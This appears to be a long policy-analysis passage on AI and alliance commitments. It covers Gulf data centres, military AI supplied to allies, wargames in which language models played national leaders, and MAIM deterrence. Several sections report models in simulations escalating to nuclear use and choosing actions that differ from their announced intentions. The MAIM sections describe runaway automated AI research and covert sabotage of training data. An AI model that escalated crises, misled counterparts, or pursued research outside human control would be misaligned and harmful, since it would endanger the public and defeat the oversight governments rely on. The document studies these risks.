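*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, published by Brookings in August 2026, considers what security commitments might come next, using Taiwan as an imperfect analogy. If the clusters that train the most advanced models become concentrated abroad, and are slow and costly to replace, the United States may end up promising to defend the places that host them. Because the clusters would be expensive to move, the host could also use them as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Brookings doubts that AI data centres will ever become as concentrated as chipmaking, so this is a warning about a possible outcome rather than a forecast.

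In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that the strikes did not change the reasons for building data centres in the Gulf. Gulf governments can pay for projects that cost $30–50 billion per gigawatt, and the region has abundant cheap energy and is close to hundreds of millions of users. Data takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the American east coast.

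Investors have so far behaved largely as he expected. By late October construction was continuing on more than $100 billion of projects, with some delays and much higher insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology. This counts against Farsakh's prediction that the war would push Gulf states towards more independence from Washington, although he did not expect them to redirect their technology investment.

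Continued building shows only that investors accept the danger, which may still be large. In September Amazon said it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had left in its Bahrain region. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened any Gulf government or fund that gave money, land or energy to AI companies aiding attacks on Iran. Because of the war, the UAE is also considering whether to spread its planned five-gigawatt campus across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This would reduce the damage from any one strike, but it would give air defences more places to cover.

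Soliman is confident that they can cope. He reports that by 6 May about 93% of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 95% of its 5,208 drones had failed to hit anything. Those rates are impressive for defending a country, but less reassuring for a single fragile building. If each drone independently has a 5% chance of getting through, a group of 20 has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. That drone could shut a data centre down without reaching the servers if it wrecked enough of the cooling equipment outside.

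The two positions are partly compatible. Soliman's argument about distance applies to answering users' requests, while Brookings worries most about training, which can happen almost anywhere. The Gulf's location is therefore no reason to put the most sensitive clusters there, though its cheap power might be. Soliman also recommends defence arrangements, possibly with the United States, that give computing sites the same priority as energy facilities. This is close to the new commitment that Brookings fears, so if the Gulf plans go ahead on his terms, the outcome Brookings warns about becomes more likely.

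### Can a building be a tripwire?

Hosts that see data centres as insurance are relying on the tripwire effect that Schelling expected from the Berlin garrison, but with American property instead of American soldiers.

Property is probably a weaker substitute. Roosevelt did not retaliate even when German submarines killed American sailors in 1941, and voters are unlikely to feel more strongly about servers. Fighting can recover a captured province but not a destroyed data centre, so a defender's reasons to fight after a strike are to prevent the next one or to protect its reputation.

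Good backups weaken the tripwire further, because the less the United States loses in an attack, the less reason it has to respond. Amazon urged its customers in Bahrain to move their work to other regions, and said that many were already running their applications elsewhere. A training cluster full of scarce processors would be much harder to replace, so it might do more to commit Washington than an ordinary cloud site.

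Ownership also makes the signal less clear. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms company, ran the damaged site at Askar, which housed Amazon's equipment. G42 is leading the large campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. Soliman explains that Gulf states provide the capital for many such projects to reduce the risk to American companies. That makes the companies more willing to build, but the host would bear more of the loss from a strike.

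A data centre that is more valuable to the United States is also a more attractive target. If the US military plans its operations on the machines, Washington would care more about losing them, but the challenger would also gain more by destroying them. In peacetime, Washington's greater stake may matter more. In a crisis that both sides expect to end in war, the challenger has a reason to strike on the first day, before the operators can move their work elsewhere. A data centre on a partner's soil could therefore strengthen deterrence while weakening crisis stability.

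An air-defence battery would probably deter an attack better than the data centre beside it, because the battery could affect the outcome of a fight. If American crews operated it, the host would also have a conventional tripwire, and the United States would have taken on a larger commitment than it did when it approved the chip exports.

### Southern Taiwan and Johor

Vogt and Kollars, of the US Naval War College, apply the Gulf experience to a conflict with China in an essay for the Modern War Institute. New data centres and undersea cables are being built in the south of Taiwan, while most analysts imagine an invasion focused on the island's main ports or the area around Taipei, in the north. Vogt and Kollars suggest that the new data centres and cables could give China another source of leverage, and that seizing AI infrastructure, perhaps intact, could become an important military task.

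Iran could not hope to capture the data centres in the Gulf, so it had no reason to spare them, but China would have to avoid bombing Taiwan's if it wanted to use them. A captured data centre might also be useful sooner than a captured chip factory because its processors are already installed, although the owners could erase the software before they left. For the United States, the change is mainly military. Its existing policy on Taiwan already covers the south of the island, but forces positioned to help Taipei might arrive too late to save a site 300 kilometres away.

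The problem is different in Johor, in southern Malaysia, where American and Chinese companies have both invested heavily. Johor lies next to Singapore, a hub for undersea cables that has little room left for data centres. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, but they think that in a wider war Beijing might press Malaysia to deny American companies access to their computers, or try to restrict data traffic between Johor and Singapore, which provides logistical support to the US military.

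Neither step would need to involve an armed attack, so even a promise as strong as the one to Qatar might not apply. Malaysia also has no defence treaty with the United States. A promise wide enough to cover diplomatic pressure would be hard to enforce, because the Malaysian government might give in to it. With no attacker to deter, Washington could then be in a dispute with Malaysia over American machines.

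Malaysia could try to stay out of such a war by barring military work from its data centres. Shaimaa Al-Mursi, an Iran specialist, told The New Arab that Gulf states may seek a similar separation between civilian and military clouds. But RUSI points out that cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients and can move work between sites almost seamlessly, so Beijing would struggle to verify a ban. The Chinese companies in Johor may offer Malaysia better protection, because an attack on the area's power supply or cables would cut off their computers too.

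## Supplying allies with military AI

Most of the AI support that a defender can give an ally's armed forces consists of software accounts, data feeds and model access that the defender or its companies control from home. Unlike troops or a large, expensive data centre, this support can stop within hours and is hard for a challenger to see. It may also let the ally attack targets that it could not find or reach before.

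The main kinds differ a good deal in these respects. The comparison below is an inference from how the systems work:

| Support | How the defender could stop it | What the challenger can see | What the ally could newly attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting and intelligence software | Close the accounts or stop the updates | Little, apart from unusually accurate strikes | Faster strikes on more targets |
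| Shared data, such as satellite images | Stop sending it | Very little | Strikes deep inside the challenger's territory |
| Cloud computing | Suspend the service | Perhaps a public contract, but not how the ally uses it | Surveillance and planning on a larger scale |
| Frontier models for cyber defence | Revoke access or substitute a weaker model | Almost nothing | A search for flaws in the challenger's own networks |
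| Autonomous weapons | Withhold updates and spare parts | The weapons, but not their software | Raids that put no crews at risk |
| Troops, for comparison | Bring them home over weeks | Bases, ships and exercises | Little without the defender's consent |

Autonomous weapons are the hardest of the AI items to take back, because once the ally has a stockpile of self-navigating drones, the defender can only let them become outdated.

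A private company may also make the decision. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) attributes this to Elon Musk's decision not to activate Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, in the area. During the 2026 war with Iran, the imaging firm Planet Labs withheld pictures of the region at the White House's request. Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows the system's responses, lets its accuracy decline or replaces the best model with an older one. She gives no case of this, but an ally would struggle to prove that it had happened.

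Sharing data with an ally carries risks for the defender. Governments usually give allies finished reports that hide their sources. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article by Erik Lin-Greenberg, points out that AI systems may need raw data in far larger quantities, and that such data can reveal exactly what a country's sensors can and cannot do. The ally may also use the data for its own purposes. Turkey, for example, may have used intelligence it received for fighting Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in northern Syria. Cryptographic methods can let several countries compute a result from their combined data without showing that data to one another. These methods would protect the defender's sources but would not control what the ally did with the result, such as a list of targets.

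### Help without soldiers

Supplying military AI appeals to a cautious defender because it can make an ally much stronger without putting the defender's own people within range. With no garrison to hit, the challenger is less likely to kill the defender's citizens by accident and draw the defender into the war. Good targeting data, unlike money, also makes the challenger less likely to win.

Supplying an ally with military AI can deter a challenger only if the challenger knows about it. If the ally counts on support that the challenger cannot see, their expectations differ in the way that made war most likely in the crisis game. A defender could reduce this danger by showing its support in a public exercise, but the challenger would then learn what it had to jam or imitate.

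AI that gives an ally earlier warning of an attack may be more valuable than AI that improves its targeting. Software that sorts through satellite images quickly could spot troops leaving their barracks while there is still time to move aircraft, call up reserves or negotiate. It also gives the ally less reason to strike first out of fear, since a government that can see an attack coming does not have to assume that one is always imminent. But the same software can find the challenger's mobile missiles, and a challenger that expects to lose them has a reason to use them early.

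The defender also gains leverage over its ally. It could keep sending early warnings of missile attacks while withholding the coordinates of targets inside the challenger's territory. This would discourage the ally from widening a war while still helping to protect its cities.

### Less time to consult

Alliances decide slowly because each member has its own interests, voters and tolerance for risk. Lin-Greenberg's main worry was that AI would leave them less time to decide. He described American exercises in which a satellite detected a simulated enemy ship, the network sent another sensor to identify it, and software chose the best weapon and passed the target to a destroyer. One country can rehearse this process until it works, but if several governments have to agree before the destroyer fires, the ship may move in the meantime.

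NATO faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Analysts had believed that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack on Western Europe, which gave NATO's leaders a week to decide how to respond. By 1978 new Soviet-bloc forces had cut the preparation time to 14 days and the time to decide to four. NATO improved its communications, held more exercises and gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for politicians. Lin-Greenberg suggests that allies could also delegate authority in advance for AI-enabled operations, but concedes that junior commanders might then use force in ways their governments did not want.

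A defender that gives a commander standing orders to decide whether to intervene has moved partway towards promising automatic intervention, even if the treaty still reserves that decision for its government. A conditional promise also requires somebody to establish who started the fighting, and a commander with four minutes to respond is unlikely to have time.

Suppose an ally's autonomous patrol boats run on software the defender supplied, and one of them sinks a customs vessel belonging to the challenger after mistaking it for a warship. The ally says the software failed. The challenger cannot tell whether this is true or whether the defender was involved. Its automated coastal defences may already have fired back. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* collects warnings of such "flash wars", which escalate faster than people can intervene. Lin-Greenberg noted that existing doctrine and law generally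 offered no guidance on whether to treat an attack by an AI-enabled system differently from one by a crewed ship. A procedure for halting every autonomous system in a combined force, like the one Global Security Review proposed, might contain the incident, but only if the challenger's systems stopped too.

Allies may also differ in how much they trust AI. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 25% of Americans said they trusted AI, compared with 17% of South Koreans and 13% of Japanese. These figures are old and describe the public rather than military officers, but allies seeing the same automated alert may still disagree about whether to believe it. An adversary could add to the confusion with a faked video of one ally's leader questioning the alliance.

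*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russia played by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the five turns covered about 24 hours. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coastguard vessels, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic crude exports, staged media footage and deniable underwater operations. Some players wanted to keep pressing, while others feared losing the public argument. Some also said the speed of the model's responses kept them under constant pressure.

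No group played the same crisis against a human Russia, so the game cannot show that the AI caused the disagreement. Specialists on Russia also thought the model was too measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, perhaps partly because its instructions penalised escalation. The game does suggest that an opponent can divide an alliance without attacking anyone, by choosing moves just short of those that would unite it.

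### The American intelligence pause of March 2025

American support for Ukraine is the best-known case of a country limiting the kind of help it gives. The United States sent weapons and intelligence but no combat troops. It stopped sharing intelligence on 5 March 2025, shortly after suspending all military aid. *Trump Administration Also Pauses Flow of Intelligence to Ukraine* (2025) reported that officials said that day that talks with Kyiv were going well and the suspension might be short. The United States restored both after talks in Jeddah on 11 March, at which Ukraine provisionally agreed to a 30-day ceasefire. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, confirmed the next day that the pause had ended, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*.

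The pause affected targeting data, satellite imagery and early warning of Russian drone and missile strikes, including those on civilians, according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. A former head of Ukraine's military intelligence told the outlet that everything from the US Defense Department had stopped, although he thought European satellites could replace some of the imagery. Ukraine had also been using American coordinates to aim its HIMARS rocket launchers, whose strikes had disabled some Russian air defences and forced Russia to move supply hubs far from the front. A Ukrainian officer told the Daily Herald that the coordinates had stopped arriving "in recent weeks", which suggests that part of the support ended before the announcement.

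The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine's position weakened during the pause in intelligence sharing. It is hard to say by how much, because the pause lasted less than a week and coincided with the halt in weapons deliveries. That overlap also makes it hard to judge how well the intelligence cut-off worked as pressure. Kyiv accepted the ceasefire proposal within six days, but it was also trying to get weapons deliveries resumed.

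Washington cut off support to Ukraine, which was under attack and had not provoked the war, to hurry it into negotiations. The cut-off included warnings that helped protect civilians. The case for withdrawable support usually assumes that the defender will withdraw it from an ally that provokes a war. But when support is easy to withdraw, the defender's government can do so for whatever aim it has at the time, so good behavior alone does not protect an ally from losing it. According to Carleton University's account, the episode raised questions about the long-term reliability of American help.

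A challenger can draw the same lesson. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the aid of 0.65 that deterred the first challenger in the crisis game arrives in equal parts over a six-month war, and that the defender has a 5% chance each month of cutting it off for good. The ally can then expect only about 84% of the aid, or 0.545, which is less than the 0.614 needed to deter the challenger. If the challenger makes the same calculation, it issues its threat, and about 65% of crises end in war.

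Just Security warned that other partners, who were also watching, might respond by sharing less of their own intelligence with the United States. That would hurt the United States as well as its allies, because AI systems for detecting a common rival work better with data from several countries.

The reports from March 2025 concern intelligence and imagery, but the lesson should also apply fairly well to AI models. Targeting software is of little use without fresh data, and an ally that had reorganised its staff around one supplier's model could find the model harder to replace than satellite pictures.

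### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have used games to study how machines would behave in a confrontation. An early example was a RAND wargame described by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. They argued that deterrence had largely been about humans trying to understand other humans. With AI, humans would also have to deter machines, and machines would have to deter humans and one another, as an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts it. RAND recommended playing more scenarios and assessing whether new systems were likely to cause escalation.

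Researchers have since run wargames with language models as the players. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, eight simulated countries ran on one of five models for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model escalated at first, whether the game began peacefully, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear use was rare. According to Stanford HAI, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025.

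In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be as little as an alert, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

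In one of Payne's scenarios, about the credibility of an alliance, the models were told that they could lose other allies if they backed down. The results depended heavily on which models were playing. On Payne's scale, 125 marks nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 all-out nuclear war.

| Players in the alliance scenario | Highest level reached | Length of the game |
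|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 on both sides | 125 | 40 turns |

This experiment comes closer than most of its kind to answering the question of third-party commitments, but it does not settle it. No model played the ally, so the game could not show whether a promise made the ally bolder. Payne also did not vary the promise, and each row is a single game. He leaves extended deterrence and games with more than two parties to future work.

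Payne argues that credibility can speed up a conflict, citing a game in which two copies of Claude believed each other's threats and reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. But two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played for 40 turns. Each pair played only one game, so the difference between the models explains the result at least as well as credibility does.

His findings about deadlines matter more for alliances. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. The median of the highest escalation level it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, an alliance that tested an advisory model in exercises without a deadline might get quite different advice from it in a crisis with only days or hours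 to decide.

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight AI models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about control of Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation almost back to baseline. The experiment varied a protector's pressure on its own ally, a neglected danger, but not the protector's promises to defend that ally against outsiders.

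Two allies might also get different advice from the same software. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven older models on 400 scenarios, swapping the names of the countries involved. The models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis, varying only the language of the prompt, and suggests that models are less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when asked in Japanese. If this holds for newer models, Tokyo and Washington could consult the same system about the same crisis and end up disagreeing more about how to respond.

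In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to treating wargames between AI models as evidence about how governments behave. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, and that a game between models only provides data about models. They are not surprised that models escalate, since the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

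Experiments with AI models in simulated crises do not show how human leaders would act, but they have a narrower use. If a defender gives its ally a model that helps to plan operations, it also supplies that model's tendencies, and both governments need to know what they are. A better test for this purpose would add an ally as a third player and compare conditional, unconditional and withdrawable promises of help. It could show whether a particular model advises an ally to take more risks when help seems certain, but not whether the ally's cabinet would follow that advice.

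### What allies could obtain in late 2026

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that America's partners in NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) lacked its resources, experience and scale, and that his office was helping them avoid its own mistakes. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) adds that allies who learn from the Pentagon will probably end up with the same systems and suppliers. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had signed agreements with seven AI companies for its classified networks. No European defence ministry has an AI budget comparable to the Pentagon's.

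Washington wants allies to buy American AI. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, explain that its American AI Export Program offers financing and plans to combine partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology. They also describe a fear in Europe and elsewhere that the United States could switch off an ally's AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. They recommend that Washington give better assurances that services will continue during geopolitical crises. The Pax Silica signatories promised only to "endeavor" to provide access, which falls well short of such an assurance.

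A dispute within the United States has given allies another reason to worry. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict use of its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Gupta observes that Anthropic could go to an American court, but a foreign armed force that relied on its model could not.

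Some allies are trying to become less dependent, but so far they have mostly changed what they depend on. South Korea has committed $75 billion to AI, yet its national model project runs on Nvidia chips. Germany's Helsing has raised €450 million to develop defence technology for NATO. Models that an ally can download and run on its own machines would be much harder to switch off, and Chinese developers offer many of them. An American cut-off could therefore push a frightened partner towards the challenger's technology, much as Snyder expected a frightened ally to seek another protector.

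Gupta proposes contracts that forbid suppliers to withdraw a service unilaterally during an active conflict. This would make a promise of AI support more believable, but the defender could no longer threaten to cut off an ally that started the war. The contract could instead distinguish between services. Missile warning and cyber defence would continue whatever the ally did, but the defender could suspend targeting data for strikes on the challenger's territory. The services would sometimes be hard to separate, since a radar picture that warns of an attack can also help to plan one.

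## Promises to allies when the crisis is over an AI lead

Defence promises normally protect something an ally already has, but a crisis over an AI lead concerns a system that does not exist yet. One power fears that a rival's project will give the rival lasting dominance, and considers wrecking the project while it still can. Other countries become involved because they host the project's computers, supply its chips or electricity, or expect a share of what it produces.

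### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction. It argues that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could invent weapons faster than anyone else. That state might achieve "subnuclear dominance", for example with a cyberweapon that destroys another country's infrastructure, but still fear nuclear retaliation. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly" by removing the threat of retaliation too, perhaps by locating every missile submarine and mobile launcher.

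They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. The developer might gain a lead that no rival could close, or lose control of the resulting systems. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so the developer's good intentions would not be enough to reassure them.

Similar fears led American officials to consider crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easier to sabotage, because training takes place in huge data centres that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no power will risk a bid for monopoly if each knows that its rivals can wreck its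 project.

They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. The last column is an inference about how an ordinary defence pact would apply.

| Step | Examples | Would a defence pact apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages | No |
| Covert sabotage | Insiders alter training data, or hackers make chips fail more often | Probably not, and the victim may not notice |
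| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station | Possibly, if the damage is severe |
| Physical attack | Missiles against data centres or their power stations | Yes, if the site is in the area the pact covers |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Yes, on the same condition |

Hendrycks and colleagues think keeping this stand-off safe will take effort. They want governments to make clear how they would respond to a threatening project, improve their cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They also propose agreements not to fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies.

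Some of this advice conflicts. Hendrycks and colleagues value cyberattacks that leave few traces, because training runs often fail on their own and an attack can look like an ordinary failure. But a developer that mistakes an attack for a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

### The critics and the replies

Unlike a nuclear launch, the automation of AI research is gradual. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that the leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a fully automated recursion is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals, for instance, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response,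 and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone notices a blackout, while a laboratory can change how it does research without outsiders knowing.

Rivals may also not see a recursion in time. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's argument that one could finish within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. They answer that in most projections it takes months to years, and that inspections would let governments agree on earlier red lines. If Abecassis is right, a cautious rival would have to act before the recursion began, on much weaker evidence.

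Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, whether or not governments adopt their proposals. The underlying fear would probably exist either way, but stockpiling cyberweapons and announcing a readiness to use them could still make a mistaken attack more likely.

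Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would stop a determined developer, since giving up loses the project just as surely as being sabotaged does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing the project is worth 100, stopping is worth 0, and continuing until a rival wrecks it costs 20. The developer then does better to continue unless the chance of successful sabotage exceeds about 83%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the race goes on, because it steers developers away from the riskiest methods and makes them spend money on protection. This is a reasonable defence, but it is weaker than the claim that nobody would dare to try.

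Delaney takes the United States as the leader and gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these put the chance of the whole sequence at about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgments, but they suggest more doubt than Hendrycks and colleagues express when they say that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers.

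### What a defence promise would change

These arguments mostly concern two rivals. The main mention of allies is Hendrycks and Khoja's remark that a recursion would gravely worry even the developer's allies, because they too would suffer if the developer lost control of it. The analysis of allies below is therefore an inference from alliance theory, not a finding about AI.

In a crisis over Taiwan, a promise succeeds if it prevents an attack. But in the MAIM stand-off, the threat of sabotage is also the main restraint on the developer, so a promise that removes the threat could let a dangerous project continue. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the project succeeded, and an open attack would have a 70% chance of stopping it. Attacking would then save the rival 70 on average, minus its losses in the war that follows.

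| Promise to defend the project's host | Rival's losses in the war | Rival's expected gain from an open attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | It attacks |
| Limited | 60 | 10 | It attacks, and the war is bigger |
| Firm | 80 | −10 | It does not attack, and the project continues |

If the rival instead expected to lose 200, attacking would save it 140, and even the firm promise would fail to deter an attack. The same happens in the version of the crisis game where no aid deters.

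The rival may also be able to sabotage the project covertly. If covert sabotage worked only 30% of the time and the rival lost 5 on average by trying it, this option would be worth 25 in the original example. The rival would still prefer an open attack, worth 30, if there were no promise, but it would choose covert sabotage under either promise. A defence promise might therefore affect how a rival sabotages the project more than whether it does so.

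If a treaty's promises depend on who started the conflict, its members also have to agree whether training a model can be an attack. Otherwise, they cannot settle who struck first when one state sabotages another's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence, but the developer's allies would say that the saboteur struck first.

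### A project on an ally's soil

Suppose an American company trains its most advanced model in a partner country that the United States has promised to defend. The promise would probably discourage a missile strike, but it would do little to stop a technician from tampering with the training data. A foreign site may also be a more tempting target than one in Texas, as the Gulf strikes suggest. Building in a remote desert would reduce casualties from an attack, but the host government would have its own reasons to retaliate, and perhaps its own allies, so the war could spread further.

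The host country could restrain the project, since it controls the land and the electricity supply. It could ban fully automated research or insist on inspections, and it has good reason to, because any missile strike on the project would hit its territory. A firm security guarantee weakens this reason, since a government that is confident of being defended and earns a great deal from the site might stop asking what the machines are doing.

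The defender could instead promise to defend the host against an attack on the site only as long as inspectors acceptable to the rival could visit. The rival would then have less reason to attack a site that allowed inspections, and the host would lose its protection if it concealed a recursion. But this would work only if the developer, which may be the defender's own leading company, let the inspectors in.

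### An ally that supplies chips or power

Hendrycks and colleagues list tampering with chip factories as a possible form of covert sabotage. Attacking a chip supplier takes longer to have an effect than attacking a data centre, because chips already installed keep working. A state that expected a breakthrough within weeks would target the data centre, while one worried about the next five years might target the chip plant. A promise to protect a supplier is therefore likely to matter earlier in the race than a promise to protect the project.

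Taiwan is the obvious case. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a Chinese invasion would damage Western AI much more than China's and could reverse the West's advantage in chips. If Beijing agreed, fear of an American lead would give it another motive to attack. An American promise to defend the island would also protect that lead, whatever Washington intended, and a firmer promise might convince Beijing that the lead would last. The war might also spread beyond the Taiwan Strait. Delaney thinks attacks on AI sites in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun.

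Electricity can create the same exposure. Canadian hydroelectric dams already help power the northeastern United States, so a rival trying to stop an American data centre there might attack a dam or transmission line in Canada, even though Canada does not run the data centre.

A security guarantee is unlikely to make a chipmaking country reckless, since the country does not decide how its customers use the chips. The greater danger is that the country stops acting as a check on dangerous AI projects. It could slow such a project by delaying deliveries, which is far safer than sabotage. But if the project belongs to its protector, it can hardly do this without putting its own defence at risk.

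### An ally promised a share of the benefits

The leader could also promise its allies access to the finished system, or protection by weapons the system makes possible. This promise probably deters sabotage the least, because it obliges nobody to fight for the project. It could still widen a war by giving the allies something to lose. A rival might feel encircled, concluding that a whole bloc planned to dominate it. Allies that expect to benefit may also stop objecting to risks that would otherwise alarm them.

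Allies would also have to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons why a future dominant power would struggle to reassure its adversaries. The first, the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would hurt a government today may be trivial once AI has made it overwhelmingly strong. The second, the type shift problem, is that the government's leaders or their aims may change as dominance comes within reach. Both problems also seem to apply to allies promised a share, who would be relying on a protector that might no longer need them.

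*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a way to make sharing harder to reverse. The leading state would install its model on other states' secured chips, and could then neither withdraw the model nor see how those states used it. Also sharing the model with the rival would reduce the rival's motive for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will negotiate to share the benefits of AI, but as part of a slow process, supervised by several countries, in which AI systems develop better AI.

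### When nobody can prove who did it

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody could trace the attack. But a defender who has promised to fight for an ally needs attribution to know whom to fight.

Treaties also leave open which cyberattacks they cover. At their 2014 summit in Wales, NATO's leaders declared that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, the alliance's collective-defence clause, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that several malicious cyber operations might together amount to an armed attack. The United States and Japan agreed in 2019 that a cyberattack could, in certain circumstances, be an armed attack under Article V of their security treaty, and that they too would decide case by case. An attacker therefore can't be sure how the allies would respond,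 or how much damage would lead them to invoke the treaty.

The US-Japan security treaty and the North Atlantic Treaty both apply only to attacks in certain places. The US-Japan treaty covers attacks in territory under Japan's administration, so it might apply to an attack on a data centre near Tokyo but not to one in Texas. NATO's collective-defence clause would cover an attack on the Texas site, but not one on American servers in Abu Dhabi.

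These treaties are poorly suited to a sabotaged training run, which might kill nobody, cause no blackout and result only in a model that performs worse than expected. NATO's wording on combined attacks fits better, but its members would have to agree that one state had caused a series of failures at a private laboratory. To persuade them, Washington might have to show some thirty governments the inner workings of its most sensitive AI project.

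Attribution also takes time. Hackers disrupted Albanian government services in July 2022, but Albania and the United States did not publicly blame Iran until September. Albania broke off diplomatic relations but did not invoke Article 5. That attack was visible from the first day, unlike one that quietly corrupts a training run.

Allies could respond to covert sabotage without knowing who was responsible. They could promise to help find the intruder, repair the damage and lend replacement computing power. This would reduce what the saboteur gained without risking a war against the wrong country. But it would also help a reckless project recover, so the helpers would again have reason to ask for inspections first.

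### Neutrality and coalitions of smaller states

A smaller state could try to stay neutral. The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war does not require a neutral country to stop private arms sales to the warring sides or close its telegraph cables to them, but any restrictions must apply equally to both. By analogy, a neutral state could rent data centres to both AI powers or to neither. However, the convention concerns wars, and a rival that feared permanent defeat would care more about what the data centres were producing than about the host's legal status. Belgium's neutrality did not protect it from invasion in 1914. A neutral country would probably be safer if it hosted ordinary AI services but refused frontier training.

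Countries in the chip supply chain could do more together. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan might agree to supply only projects that accepted inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, provide a simple way to see what this would require. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans across all kinds of thinking.) They set out the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma:

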